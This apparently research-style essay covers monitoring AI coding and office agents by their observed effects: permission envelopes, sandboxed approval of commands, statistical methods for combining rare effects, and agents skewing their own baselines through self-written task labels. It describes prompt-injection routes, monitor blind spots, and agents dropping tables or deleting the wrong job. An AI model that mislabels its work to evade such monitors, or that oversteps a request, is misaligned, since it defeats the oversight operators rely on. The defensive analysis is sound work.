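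On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope had an F1 score of 94.5%. It found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or 9.6%. SkillScope then rewrote skills so that these actions ran only when the task called for them. This reduced the number of over-privileged actions by 88.6%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task in the test.

An operator could use the same test to recognise a needed effect that nobody mentioned, because the task would fail without it. But the test requires a safe copy of the environment, and sensible precautions can fail it. A database migration succeeds without a backup, so the backup would count as unnecessary.

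It would be simpler for users to state the limits themselves. This also helps the agent, because coding agents take more unrequested actions when the prompt doesn't say what they are authorised to do.

### Errors in the envelope

A language model can write an envelope that is too loose or too strict, as the limits on Alice's emails show, and the quality of the model probably matters. Shi and colleagues reported that 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Progent when the agent used GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues found that 9.4% succeeded when it used GPT-4o-mini. The weaker model may explain much of the difference, although researchers may also tune a competing system less carefully than their own.

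An operator can limit the damage by setting fixed rules that no task-specific policy can override. Progent supports this, so an operator could forbid deletions in production even if the generated policy permits them. Software can also check the fixed rules. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of Tether's rules hold for permitted sequences of actions of any length. One property is that files marked secret never leave the local network. The proofs assume that Tether has identified each action correctly and that someone has marked the right files as secret.

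Having ordinary code enforce the envelope also helps, even if a model wrote the envelope. Sistla and colleagues gave Tether's rules and task-specific lists to Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model approves or refuses actions. Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks that Tether caught and was inconsistent about hosts not on the list.

### Commands with hidden effects

An envelope for tool calls may permit a command without anyone knowing what the command will do. For example, "make clean" usually deletes files that a program can rebuild, but each project defines the command in its own file, and that definition could also delete the source code.

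*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, which runs each shell command before deciding whether to approve it. CAPER saves the state of an isolated container with no network access, runs the command there and traces its system calls. It reduces the trace to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, reads of protected data and output. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

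In one case, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also drops three tables. Auto Mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data was being lost without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

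The evidence was partly luck, because the command also compacted the database after dropping the tables. Without that step, the file might not have shrunk, since some databases, such as SQLite, normally keep freed space in the file until someone compacts it. A report that counts tables and rows would be more reliable than one that measures file size.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, contains 682 programming tasks in which an obvious way of carrying out the request causes harm, such as leaking a password. With CAPER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without approval and between 14.8% and 21.2% with six other systems. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

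The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 harmful tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and command. CAPER blocked the command in 86 of the 102 harmful tasks and in one of the harmless twins. Eight of the harmful tasks still ended in damage.

They also tried predicting the effects instead of observing them. A language model read the command and the files it referred to, and gave the approver its prediction. Harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with observed effects, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. A request can therefore show which effects are acceptable, but it is a poor guide to what a particular command will do.

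CAPER doesn't write an envelope in advance, so the approver's idea of what the request permits can vary between decisions. An operator could instead compare the observed effects with an envelope written before the run. Both approaches work only for effects that the system can undo. A bank transfer can't be tried out first, and a program that detects the container could wait until later to do damage. Neither benchmark includes such a program.

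### Harmless steps that cause harm together

Conseca checks each call without considering earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that flooding an inbox is harmful even though sending one email may be harmless. Every email in the flood could satisfy the same limits. The envelope could include a maximum number of emails, but a request seldom implies one. A baseline for the number of emails per run would flag the flood without anyone choosing a maximum.

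Counting doesn't help when the harm depends on where the data came from. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, copies a confidential list of servers into the report, and uploads it again with the same command. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because it labels the list as sensitive and passes the label to any file that receives data from it, even if the data goes through several temporary files first.

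This works because someone marked the list as sensitive before the run. It can't detect malicious code that an agent inserts into a file the agent is allowed to edit, since no protected data moves and no forbidden path changes. Sistla and colleagues estimate that a language model must examine the content in 28.2% of the recorded runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other.

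## Should effects be judged one at a time or in combination?

A baseline can reveal a harmful combination of effects only if the combination itself is unusual. Tether, which follows data from file to file, does not have this limit.

Suppose the invented company has records of 10,000 refactorings, about five months' worth. The agent read credentials in 4% of them, usually to run tests against a database, and contacted a new external host in 5%, usually to download a library. A new run does both. If the monitor applies a separate 1% threshold to each effect, it passes the run, because the tail probabilities of 4% and 5% are both above the threshold.

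If the two effects were independent, they would occur together in 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of runs, or 20 of the 10,000. The records contain only one such run. Independence would produce a count that low less than once in ten million times, so legitimate refactorings almost never combine the two effects. The pair, which is also what stealing a password would look like, therefore has a tail probability of 2/10,001, or about 0.02%.

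Assuming independence can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a refactoring changes 300 files and runs the test suite unusually often, so that each effect has a tail probability of 2%. If the effects were independent, both would be this high in 0.04% of runs, or less than one a month. But larger refactorings need more testing. If 60% of the runs in the top 2% for files are also in the top 2% for tests, the true figure is 1.2%, or 24 runs a month, and a monitor that multiplied the probabilities would flag all 24. A refactoring that changes 300 files and runs hardly any tests would be much more unusual, but upper limits on the separate effects can't detect that combination.

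### Ways to combine effects

The simplest method tests each effect separately and corrects for the number of tests. With 30 independent effects and a 1% threshold for each, 26% of legitimate runs would exceed at least one limit. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.033% per effect. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 1%, whether or not the effects are independent. With the rank formula, though, a threshold of 0.033% requires 2,999 past runs. Holm's correction flags the same runs as Bonferroni but can list more effects in an alert.

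An operator can avoid such a strict threshold by taking the smallest of the 30 tail probabilities in each run as that run's score, then calibrating the score on other legitimate runs. This needs only 99 calibration runs for a 1% threshold, provided fitted curves supply tail probabilities fine enough to rank the runs. It also accounts for effects that rise together, but it can't detect an unusual combination of two effects that are each ordinary on their own.

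Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all m effects:

X = −2 · Σᵢ ln uᵢ

If the effects are independent and their tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For two effects, the combined tail probability is q(1 − ln q), where q is the product of their tail probabilities. This gives 1.4% for the credentials and the new host, and 0.35% for the files and the tests. At a 1% threshold, Fisher's method therefore flags only the ordinary run and misses the suspicious one.

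Fisher's method is better at detecting many small deviations. If ten of 30 effects each have a tail probability of 5% and the rest contribute an average amount, the combined tail probability is about 0.1%, although none of the effects would be flagged under Bonferroni's limit. But if one effect has a tail probability of 0.01% and the other 29 contribute an average amount, the combined tail probability is about 7%, so the method could miss a single extreme deletion among routine effects. Agents' counts also contain many zeros, each with a tail probability of 1, so the operator should calibrate X on past runs instead of using the chi-squared distribution.

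The Mahalanobis distance, which Weston and colleagues used for card accounts, does allow for correlation. For two effects measured in standard deviations from their averages, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the logarithms of files changed and tests run have a correlation of 0.9. A run two standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (d²) of 4.2, well below the limit of 9.2 that 1% of runs would exceed if the data were normally distributed. A run one standard deviation above average on files and one below on tests has d² = 20, so the monitor flags it.

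This works poorly for rare yes-or-no effects. In the 10,000 refactorings, the correlation between reading credentials and contacting a new host is only about −0.04, because most runs do neither. A run that does both has d² = 45, compared with 43 if the effects were independent. The distance therefore hardly distinguishes a pair that occurred once from a pair that occurred 20 times.

A copula describes how effects vary together separately from how each one varies alone. The common Gaussian version converts each tail probability into a position on a bell curve and estimates the correlations between those positions. This keeps heavy-tailed amounts, such as bytes and money, from distorting the correlations. However, it assumes that two effects become nearly independent at sufficiently extreme values, which may be wrong when one large job makes both large.

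An isolation forest does not rely on that assumption. Each of its trees divides the runs using a randomly chosen effect and cut-off, and repeats this until the runs are separated. Unusual runs tend to end up alone after few divisions, so a run with a low average number of divisions across the trees gets a high anomaly score. But with 30 effects, many trees will never divide on both effects in a suspicious pair.

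Density models estimate the probability of the whole effect record. Some add together many bell curves, as the model for electrical transformers did, while others use neural networks. In principle, both kinds can learn any combination of effects, given enough runs.

| Method, with 30 effects | Data needed in each stratum | How well it explains an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tests | 2,999 runs with Bonferroni and ranks, or at least 99 calibration runs for the smallest tail probability | Very well: it names the effect and how rare it is |
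| Fisher's method | Good tail estimates for every effect, plus calibration runs | Fairly well: it lists each effect's contribution, but says nothing about pairs |
| Mahalanobis distance | At least 31 runs to compute it, and several hundred for stable correlations | Moderately: a reviewer has to work out which effects don't fit together |
| Copula | The same, plus good tail estimates for every effect | Moderately, for the same reason |
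| Isolation forest | Usually a few hundred runs | Poorly: the score averages many random trees |
| Density model | Often thousands of runs | Poorly, unless the model has a separate term for each effect |

### How quickly the data run out

A monitor that relies on counts of how often each pair of effects has occurred is simple, but it can raise many false alerts. Thirty effect types make 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2). Suppose a stratum has 300 past runs and each effect occurs independently in 5% of them. The expected count for a pair is 300 × 0.0025, or 0.75, and about 47% of the pairs will never have occurred. If the monitor flagged every run with a new pair, it would flag nearly 30% of legitimate runs.

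A low probability for one pair of effects isn't suspicious by itself. Each pair here has a probability of only 0.25%, but there are so many pairs that about 45% of runs contain at least one.

If two effects would appear together in 0.2% of runs were they independent, the earlier 3/n rule requires about 1,500 runs without the pair to show that legitimate runs avoid it. A Bonferroni correction for 435 pairs raises that to about 4,500. The company would complete that many refactorings in just over two months, but a task type with 500 runs a month would take nine months.

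Using fewer effect types would help more than waiting for more data. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight families of sensitive action for one agent platform, including external sending, destructive writing, access to secrets and changes of privilege. Eight families make only 28 pairs, but each family mixes different acts, so routine and dangerous deletions would be counted together.

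### MCODE

Multivariate conditional outlier detection, or MCODE, turns a question about combinations into one question per effect. Hong and Hauskrecht (2015), in *MCODE*, developed it for records with many yes-or-no outputs, such as the tags on an image. For each output yᵢ, a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) estimates

ρᵢ = P(yᵢ | x, all the other outputs)

where x is the context. A record with 30 outputs thus becomes a list of 30 probabilities.

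In the credentials example, 400 runs read credentials and only one of them also contacted a new host. A run that reads credentials therefore has about a 0.25% chance of contacting a new host, instead of 5%, and a run that contacts a new host has a 0.2% chance of reading credentials, instead of 4%. From either number, the reviewer can see that the combination is the problem. Conversely, running many tests becomes likely given that the agent changed many files. The logistic regressions represent pairs of effects well, but they can miss three effects that are unusual only when all three occur.

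Hong and Hauskrecht tried five ways to score the list of probabilities. One multiplies the probabilities and another uses only the lowest. The other three apply ordinary detectors to the list: a robust Mahalanobis distance, a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours.

They used six datasets of videos, images, texts, patients and genes, and flipped 0.5% of the outputs at random to create errors. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that an altered case scores higher than an unaltered one. The transformation improved the support vector machine on all six datasets, for example from 0.562 to 0.936 on the patient records. LOF improved on three and already scored 1.000 on the other three without the transformation.

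Some of those perfect scores may come from the design of the test. Hong and Hauskrecht resampled small test sets to 5,000 cases before altering any outputs. If they did this for the patient records, each test record would have had about 50 identical copies, and an altered copy would be easy to spot beside them.

They also varied the number of wrong outputs per case on three datasets. Errors in only one or two outputs were difficult to detect with any of the methods. As the number rose, the versions with the transformation improved quickly, while ordinary LOF and the ordinary robust distance hardly changed.

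Hong and Hauskrecht (2016) compare separate and joint scoring more directly in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*. They altered 1% of the cases in eight datasets and left the altered cases in the training data, as an operator with undetected bad runs would have to. Separate scoring predicts each output from the context alone, while joint scoring also uses the other outputs. The table gives average precision, the share of alerts that were correct, for alert rates of up to 1%. Of the two datasets shown, one contains video frames with 101 possible tags and the other contains business news with 30 possible topics.

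| Dataset | Outputs altered per case | Ordinary LOF | Separate | Joint | Joint, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 2.5% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Video | 5% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Video | 10% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Video | 20% | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Business news | 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Business news | 5% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
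| Business news | 10% | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Business news | 20% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Joint scoring helped most when only a few outputs were wrong. The unweighted joint score did worse than separate scoring when a fifth of the business topics were altered, and at every level of alteration tested on a dataset of arts news. One likely reason is that each prediction depends on the other outputs, so several wrong outputs can skew all the models' predictions at once.

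The weighted version weights each output by the inverse of its average prediction error, so outputs that the model predicts reliably count for more. In an agent monitor, this would favour rare effects. If the models predicted only overall rates, a deletion that occurs in 0.1% of runs would have a weight of about 500, and an effect that occurs in 40% of runs a weight of about 2. That suits irreversible acts, but a few rare effects could dominate the score, so the operator should cap the weights.

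Random flips are also unlike the effects of a hijacked agent, which serve a purpose and may fit together well. MCODE in this form records only whether an effect occurred. An operator could add outputs such as "more than 100 files", but would then have to train more models.

### Combinations chosen by reasoning

People can also name dangerous combinations in advance. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each ability is common and useful, but all three together let an attacker hide instructions in the content and have the agent send the data out.

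Users can easily create such combinations by accident through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that each supply one or more tools. It found that 121 take in external content, 149 reach private data and 89 have network access, but only two combine all three. Checking servers individually would miss nearly every case, because users usually create the combination by connecting several servers.

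Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check. For example, a travel assistant may search the web and use private details if the user confirms each booking. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

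Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes Meta's addition of changing state, since his own rule covers only data theft. But Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus changing state as safe. Willison objected on Hacker News (as simonw) that this pair can do harm even without private data. One example is the invented payment run that edits 50 files because of instructions in an invoice. Neither rule is designed for a case like PocketOS, where the agent made a mistake with no attacker involved, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the risks its rule doesn't cover.

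Both rules concern what an agent can do. A monitor can instead apply them to what the agent did, but the combination may still be routine. Each of the invented company's 7,000 monthly support replies involves reading a customer's message, looking up the account and sending an answer. An alert for all three actions together would flag 70% of the company's runs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) found that agents read from memory and then sent a message in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

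Named combinations therefore need a task condition as much as single effects do. For support replies, the rule could flag an agent that reads one customer's data and sends it to someone else. The order of effects also matters, because a message sent before the agent opened any private data can't contain that data.

### A practical mix

An operator can reasonably use three checks together, because they miss different things:

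| Check | Share of the 1% false alarm limit | Example of what it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest separate tail probability | 0.5% | A payment run that edits 50 files |
| Short list of named combinations | 0.2% | A run that reads credentials and then contacts a new host |
| One joint score | 0.3% | A refactoring that changes 300 files and runs almost no tests |

The total false alarm rate is at most the sum of the three, even if the checks often flag the same runs. At the invented company, the limits of 50, 20 and 30 false alarms a month add up to at most 100. With the rank formula, the separate check needs at least 199 calibration runs in each stratum and the joint score needs at least 333.

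The named list should contain perhaps five to ten combinations, each with a reason that a reviewer can understand. The list works from a new tenant's first run, before there is any history of pairs. Before using a combination, the operator should count how many legitimate runs contain it and narrow the definition if there are too many. The operator may accept more false alarms for combinations that involve irreversible acts.

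A capped version of weighted MCODE seems the best starting point for the joint score. The operator can train it on all task types together, with the task as part of the context, and then calibrate it within each type. An alert can list the two or three effects with the lowest conditional probabilities, so the reviewer has more than a single number.

The case for this mix rests on arithmetic and on results from tagged videos and news articles. No published study seems to apply separate tests, named combinations and a joint score to the same agent runs. We therefore don't know how many harmful runs can be detected only by judging effects in combination, or whether the joint score would find enough of them to justify 30 false alarms a month. The benchmarks from Yang and colleagues could help, because they label whole runs as safe or unsafe and include risks that appear only at a later action.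 But the runs are synthetic, so they can't show how often two effects occur together in a company's ordinary work.

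## What if the agent can influence its own baseline?

A monitor has to compare a run with the right group of past runs, whether it judges effects separately or together. Editing 50 files is unusual for a payment run, but about a third of refactorings edit at least that many. If the agent decides which group its run belongs to, classifying a payment run as a refactoring could make those edits look normal.

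An agent can affect many of the facts a monitor might condition on. It may write a task label or a plan, choose which tools to load, divide the work among sub-agents (other agents it starts and instructs), and leave notes that later runs use. It can mislead the monitor this way without meaning to. Suppose the agent misreads "sort out the Miller invoice" as a request to fix the invoicing code. It plans a code change, labels the run "refactoring" and edits 50 files. The label fits the edits because both come from the same misreading.

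Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had labeled that run, it would probably have written "cancel the user's job".

A separate classifier also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones as the agent. Suppose the agent misreads ten of the invented company's 1,000 monthly payment requests. If the agent writes the labels, all ten labels are wrong. A classifier with a 4% error rate would mislabel 0.4 of the ten on average if its errors were independent of the agent's. Both may misread ambiguous requests, so the true figure is probably higher.

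### Conditioning on a consequence

Statisticians call this error conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning a variable that the treatment can change. *A First Course in Causal Inference* traces the rule against it to papers from 1957 and 1984. The error is still common. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

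For a monitor, the treatment is the agent's departure from the request, whatever the reason for it. Let D be 1 if the agent departs from the request and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be the task the agent is actually doing. Then

D → M → E

and the agent's label is a record of M. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses the term over-control bias for what happens when an analyst controls for a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. Doing so removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. A correct payment run edits no files and the misread one edits 50, which is a large difference. Among runs labelled "refactoring", where the median is 30, the difference almost disappears.

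The bias can also go the other way. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a trial of whether a civics class increases voting. If researchers compare only students whose political interest is low after the class, the two groups will differ, because the class will have raised the interest of those who took it and were open to it. Those who took it and remain uninterested may be the least likely to vote, so the class could appear to reduce turnout. Similarly, suppose a new version of the company's agent starts to label small refactorings "bug fix". The remaining refactorings are larger on average, so the new version seems to edit more files even if it handles every request as the old one did.

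The analogy is imperfect because a monitor predicts what legitimate runs do, while these researchers estimate the effect of a treatment. An agent's label may well improve the prediction, but a variable that improves prediction can still hide the behaviour that the monitor should catch, as with the sales employee's exports.

Leaving the variable out also has a drawback. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) finds both usual responses hard to justify. Including the variable is right only if the treatment didn't affect it, and dropping it is right only if it doesn't influence how the outcome would have developed without treatment. Neither condition is likely to hold for the tools an agent loads, because they reflect the agent's mistakes as well as what the task requires.

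The paper's own assumption is about the value the variable would have had without the treatment. For an agent, that value would be the set of tools a correct run of the same request would load. The operator could estimate this set from the request and past runs. Sometimes the platform can measure the fact independently. For example, if the agent claims in its plan that 900 files refer to a module, software can count them.

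### What a self-chosen label costs

If the agent can choose any label, a run passes whenever at least one label would allow it. For a single effect, the tail probability that matters is therefore the largest one available:

u = maxₜ P(E ≥ e | t)

The pooled tail probability is a weighted average of the same quantities, so it can't exceed this maximum. A monitor that lets the agent choose the label is therefore never stricter on a single effect than one that ignores the task.

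At the invented company, the most permissive limit is 400 files, for refactorings, while the pooled limit was about 190. Suppose a payment run edits 300 files. About 2% of refactorings edit at least that many, so the run passes if it is labeled "refactoring". The pooled tail probability is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%, so the pooled monitor would have flagged it. Dividing runs by task would therefore have left the company with a weaker limit on file edits than pooling them.

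This is the worst case. If an agent labels 990 of 1,000 payments correctly, the strict limit still applies to those 990. The label also applies to every effect in the run, so the task-conditioned monitor would still flag a payment labelled "refactoring" for making a transfer, which the pooled monitor would miss.

### Who controls each variable

| Who controls the value | Examples | Safe use in a baseline |
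| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Login session, tools granted, model version, the hosting provider's inventory | Can raise or lower limits |
| User | The request, the form or button used | Can raise or lower limits, within absolute limits |
| Third parties | Text of emails, invoices and web pages, names of received files | Can lower limits but not raise them |
| Agent | Task label, plan, tools loaded, instructions to sub-agents, run length, saved notes | Can lower limits but not raise them |

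It seems safest to classify each value by the least trusted party that could have changed it before the monitor reads it. For example, if a user writes a ticket and the agent summarises it, the summary belongs in the last row. A provider's inventory counts as a platform record only if the agent has no permission to edit it.

In Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues similarly divide tools into trusted and untrusted. In an email application, they trust the contact list and saved drafts, which the application manages, but not emails or attachments, which outsiders can write. Classifying by tool may be too coarse, since a draft that the agent saved in an earlier run would count as trusted. Recording who wrote each draft would solve this.

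Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust the agent's own reports of where each value in a tool call came from. Their learned classifier therefore also compares each value with all the text the agent has retrieved from untrusted sources. This can reveal that a value the agent attributed to the user appears in an email. The next check treats a value as unverifiable if the source the agent named doesn't contain it. These comparisons work best for copied values. A total that the agent calculated may not appear in any source, so a text search can't confirm where it came from.

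Conseca writes its policy from the request and trusted context before the run, to keep the agent from influencing it. As a result, the policy can't account for requests that depend on unread data. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user for more context or removing unsafe content from tool results. The agent can still influence the policy, because the prototype trusts file and folder names, some of which the agent may have created in earlier runs.

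The classifier in Auto Mode, the approval feature in Claude Code, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. Including the explanations and tool results also made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went beyond the request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't give figures for these comparisons. Because the classifier in Auto Mode doesn't see tool results, it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

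### Fixing the conditions in advance

The operator can fix the task label before the agent's first action, using the application's label or a classifier that reads only the request. Sub-agents should inherit this label. Otherwise, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's request, and Anthropic notes that any task the main agent delegates then looks fully authorised. Auto Mode therefore checks the instruction when the main agent delegates a task, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the main agent receives the results. A monitor of effects should also compare the combined effects of all sub-agents with the baseline for the original request.

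By contrast, the monitor should look up facts about a resource when the agent acts, because nobody knows in advance which resources the agent will affect. In the PocketOS case, recording the environment as "staging" in advance would have repeated the agent's mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two examples. Auto Mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code, and it checks the state of the code repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

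Anthropic added this information and rules for handling data after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The share of attacks that Auto Mode missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Several things changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much the platform's records contributed.

The main drawback of a fixed label is that someone has to approve a new one whenever legitimate work changes direction, and users may not look closely. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that asking once about the whole task is better than asking about each action. If the user reads the plan before approving it, the plan becomes closer to a variable that the user controls.

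### Strict labels and absolute limits

When the request fits several task types, the monitor can apply the strictest limit among them. The request must determine which types are plausible, not the agent's plan. The agent's own label can still be useful if it can only make the limit stricter:

limit = min(limit for the platform's label, limit for the agent's label)

If the agent labels a refactoring "payment", this rule will flag the requested edits. The flag is a false alarm about the edits, but it may show that the agent has misunderstood the task. Reviewing every disagreement between the two labels would take too much time, because a classifier that is wrong 4% of the time would give the company about 400 disagreements a month even if the agent made no mistakes. The company could record them all and review only those that also involve a sensitive effect.

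Even the user's own words can be read as permitting too much. Auto Mode let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

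Absolute limits apply whatever the label. For example, Auto Mode's classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending secrets to outside services. A user who needs such an action has to leave Auto Mode or run the command themselves. This interrupts legitimate work, and the limit protects only users who stay in Auto Mode.

Absolute limits work well for effects that no task type needs, but poorly for file edits. Any limit much below 400 files would flag more than 1% of refactorings, so an absolute limit could hardly be stricter than the limit the agent would get by choosing its own label.

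### Monitoring the mix of labels

A change in labelling can move a baseline even if everyone is honest. Hospitals in several countries publish a mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected for their patients, times 100. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Deaths had hardly changed, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at one of the trust's two hospitals. Staff there were recording fewer secondary diagnoses per patient, so the patients looked healthier on paper. Mohammed and Stevens couldn't say how much of the rise this explained, but they recommend examining observed and expected deaths separately.

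Incentives can push labels in the opposite direction. American insurers that run private Medicare plans receive more money for patients with more serious diagnoses. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that these plans generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same patients would have under traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for the labels that agents write.

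Suppose 200 of the invented company's monthly payment runs are labeled "refactoring" and edit 50 files each. The observed total rises from 112,000 to 122,000 files. Refactorings average about 56 files, so the expected total rises from 112,000 to 123,200, and the ratio of observed to expected edits falls to 0.99. The average for refactorings falls slightly and the average for payments stays at zero, so both groups look normal.

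The label counts would reveal the problem, because the number of payments drops from 1,000 to 800. But this method detects only large shifts. Chance alone can easily move the monthly count by 30, so ten mislabelled runs would go unnoticed. To find those, the company would have to compare each label with a platform record, such as the button the employee clicked.

The real mix of tasks also varies, which can distort comparisons between agents. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* gives an example of two hospitals with the same death rate for urgent patients and the same rate for non-urgent ones. Their ratios are 136 and 61 because one has mostly non-urgent patients and the other mostly urgent ones. If both are judged on the same mix, each scores 100. An operator comparing two versions of an agent should likewise apply one fixed mix of task types to both, though this can't correct wrong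 labels.

### Reviewing history before using it

The agent can also influence its baseline by deciding what gets recorded. *Administrative records mask racially biased policing* analyses a similar problem. If police discriminate when choosing whom to investigate, estimates based on their records can severely understate the discrimination or hide it entirely. An operator should therefore build the baseline from logs that the platform writes, not from the agent's summaries of its work.

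The company can't review all 10,000 runs a month before adding them to the history. It could prioritize the runs that exceed a current limit, since they are the most likely to raise it. The monitor already sends these runs, at most 100 a month, to reviewers. A reviewer would confirm the task label as well as the effects. The other runs could enter the history after a delay, but the baseline would then take longer to adapt when legitimate work changes.

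Bad habits that stay below the limits would still enter the history without review. The company could use ten of its reviews each month to check randomly chosen runs, or 120 a year. Even if all 120 were legitimate, up to about 2.5% of the runs in the history could be bad.

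## How is a conditioned baseline tested?

Random reviews give a rough idea of how many bad runs are in the history, but they turn up too few to measure how often the monitor misses them. If one run in 1,000 at the invented company were harmful, 120 reviews a year would turn up one about every eight years. The operator therefore has to create harmful cases and count how many the monitor flags. The easiest way is to copy the effect record of a legitimate run and alter it, which researchers call injecting an anomaly.

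### A test protocol

1. Set aside the most recent month of legitimate runs, along with every run by a randomly chosen tenth of users.
2. Fit the baseline and set its limits on the remaining runs, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate in each stratum.
3. Measure the false alarm rate in each stratum on the runs set aside, separately for familiar and new users.
4. Inject anomalies into copies of those runs in each stratum, without changing the limits.
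5. Report the miss rate for each stratum and each kind of injection, with the number of cases and a 95% interval.

A random split would put runs of the same scheduled job in both the training and test sets, so the monitor would be tested on near-copies of runs it had learned from. A monitor can do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Agent-Sentry's learned classifier raised about ten times as many false alarms on tasks from outside its dataset as on held-out runs from within it. Splitting by time shows whether the limits still work after an update to the agent or the end of a quarter. Splitting by user shows whether the baseline describes a kind of work or the habits of particular people.

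The limits have to stay fixed because any monitor catches more when it is allowed more false alarms. Anomaly researchers often report the area under a curve, which covers every possible limit, instead of choosing one. Li and van Leeuwen also report precision among the n highest-scoring cases, where n is the number of anomalies they injected. An operator never knows n. A monitor can also rank cases well but detect nothing at its threshold, as Gao's did.

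The false alarm rate needs an interval too. If the monitor flags ten of 1,000 held-out payments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Enlarging an effect

The simplest injection makes an existing effect bigger. *Detecting Outliers in Data with Correlated Measures* (2018) adds a random amount between zero and a chosen maximum to one measurement. Li and van Leeuwen object that an addition near zero leaves the record normal and a very large one is too easy to detect, so they move each measurement by 10% to 50% of its range.

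Setting the size of a change as a share of the range works badly for amounts of money. If the largest of 1,000 supplier payments is $180,000 and the median is about $2,000, the smallest permitted change is about $18,000, or nine times the median. A test is more informative if it multiplies the amount by 2, 10 or 100 and reports the results for each factor separately.

If payments follow the log-normal curve used earlier and the limit is $60,000, the monitor misses 77% of payments that an error has made ten times too large and 21% of those made a hundred times too large, because they are still below the limit. More data on the same task type would not change these rates much. If tenfold errors matter, the baseline needs another condition, such as the amount on the purchase order.

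### Adding a foreign effect

A second kind of injection adds an effect that doesn't belong to the task, such as a deletion during a support reply or 50 edited files during a payment. Hong and Hauskrecht chose which outputs to alter at random, but random choices produce many combinations that no agent would cause.

The list of foreign effects should come from people who know the task, or from an expected-effect envelope. If the operator instead chooses effects that have never occurred in the stratum, the test will show very little, because the baseline will flag nearly all of them by construction when the stratum has enough runs.

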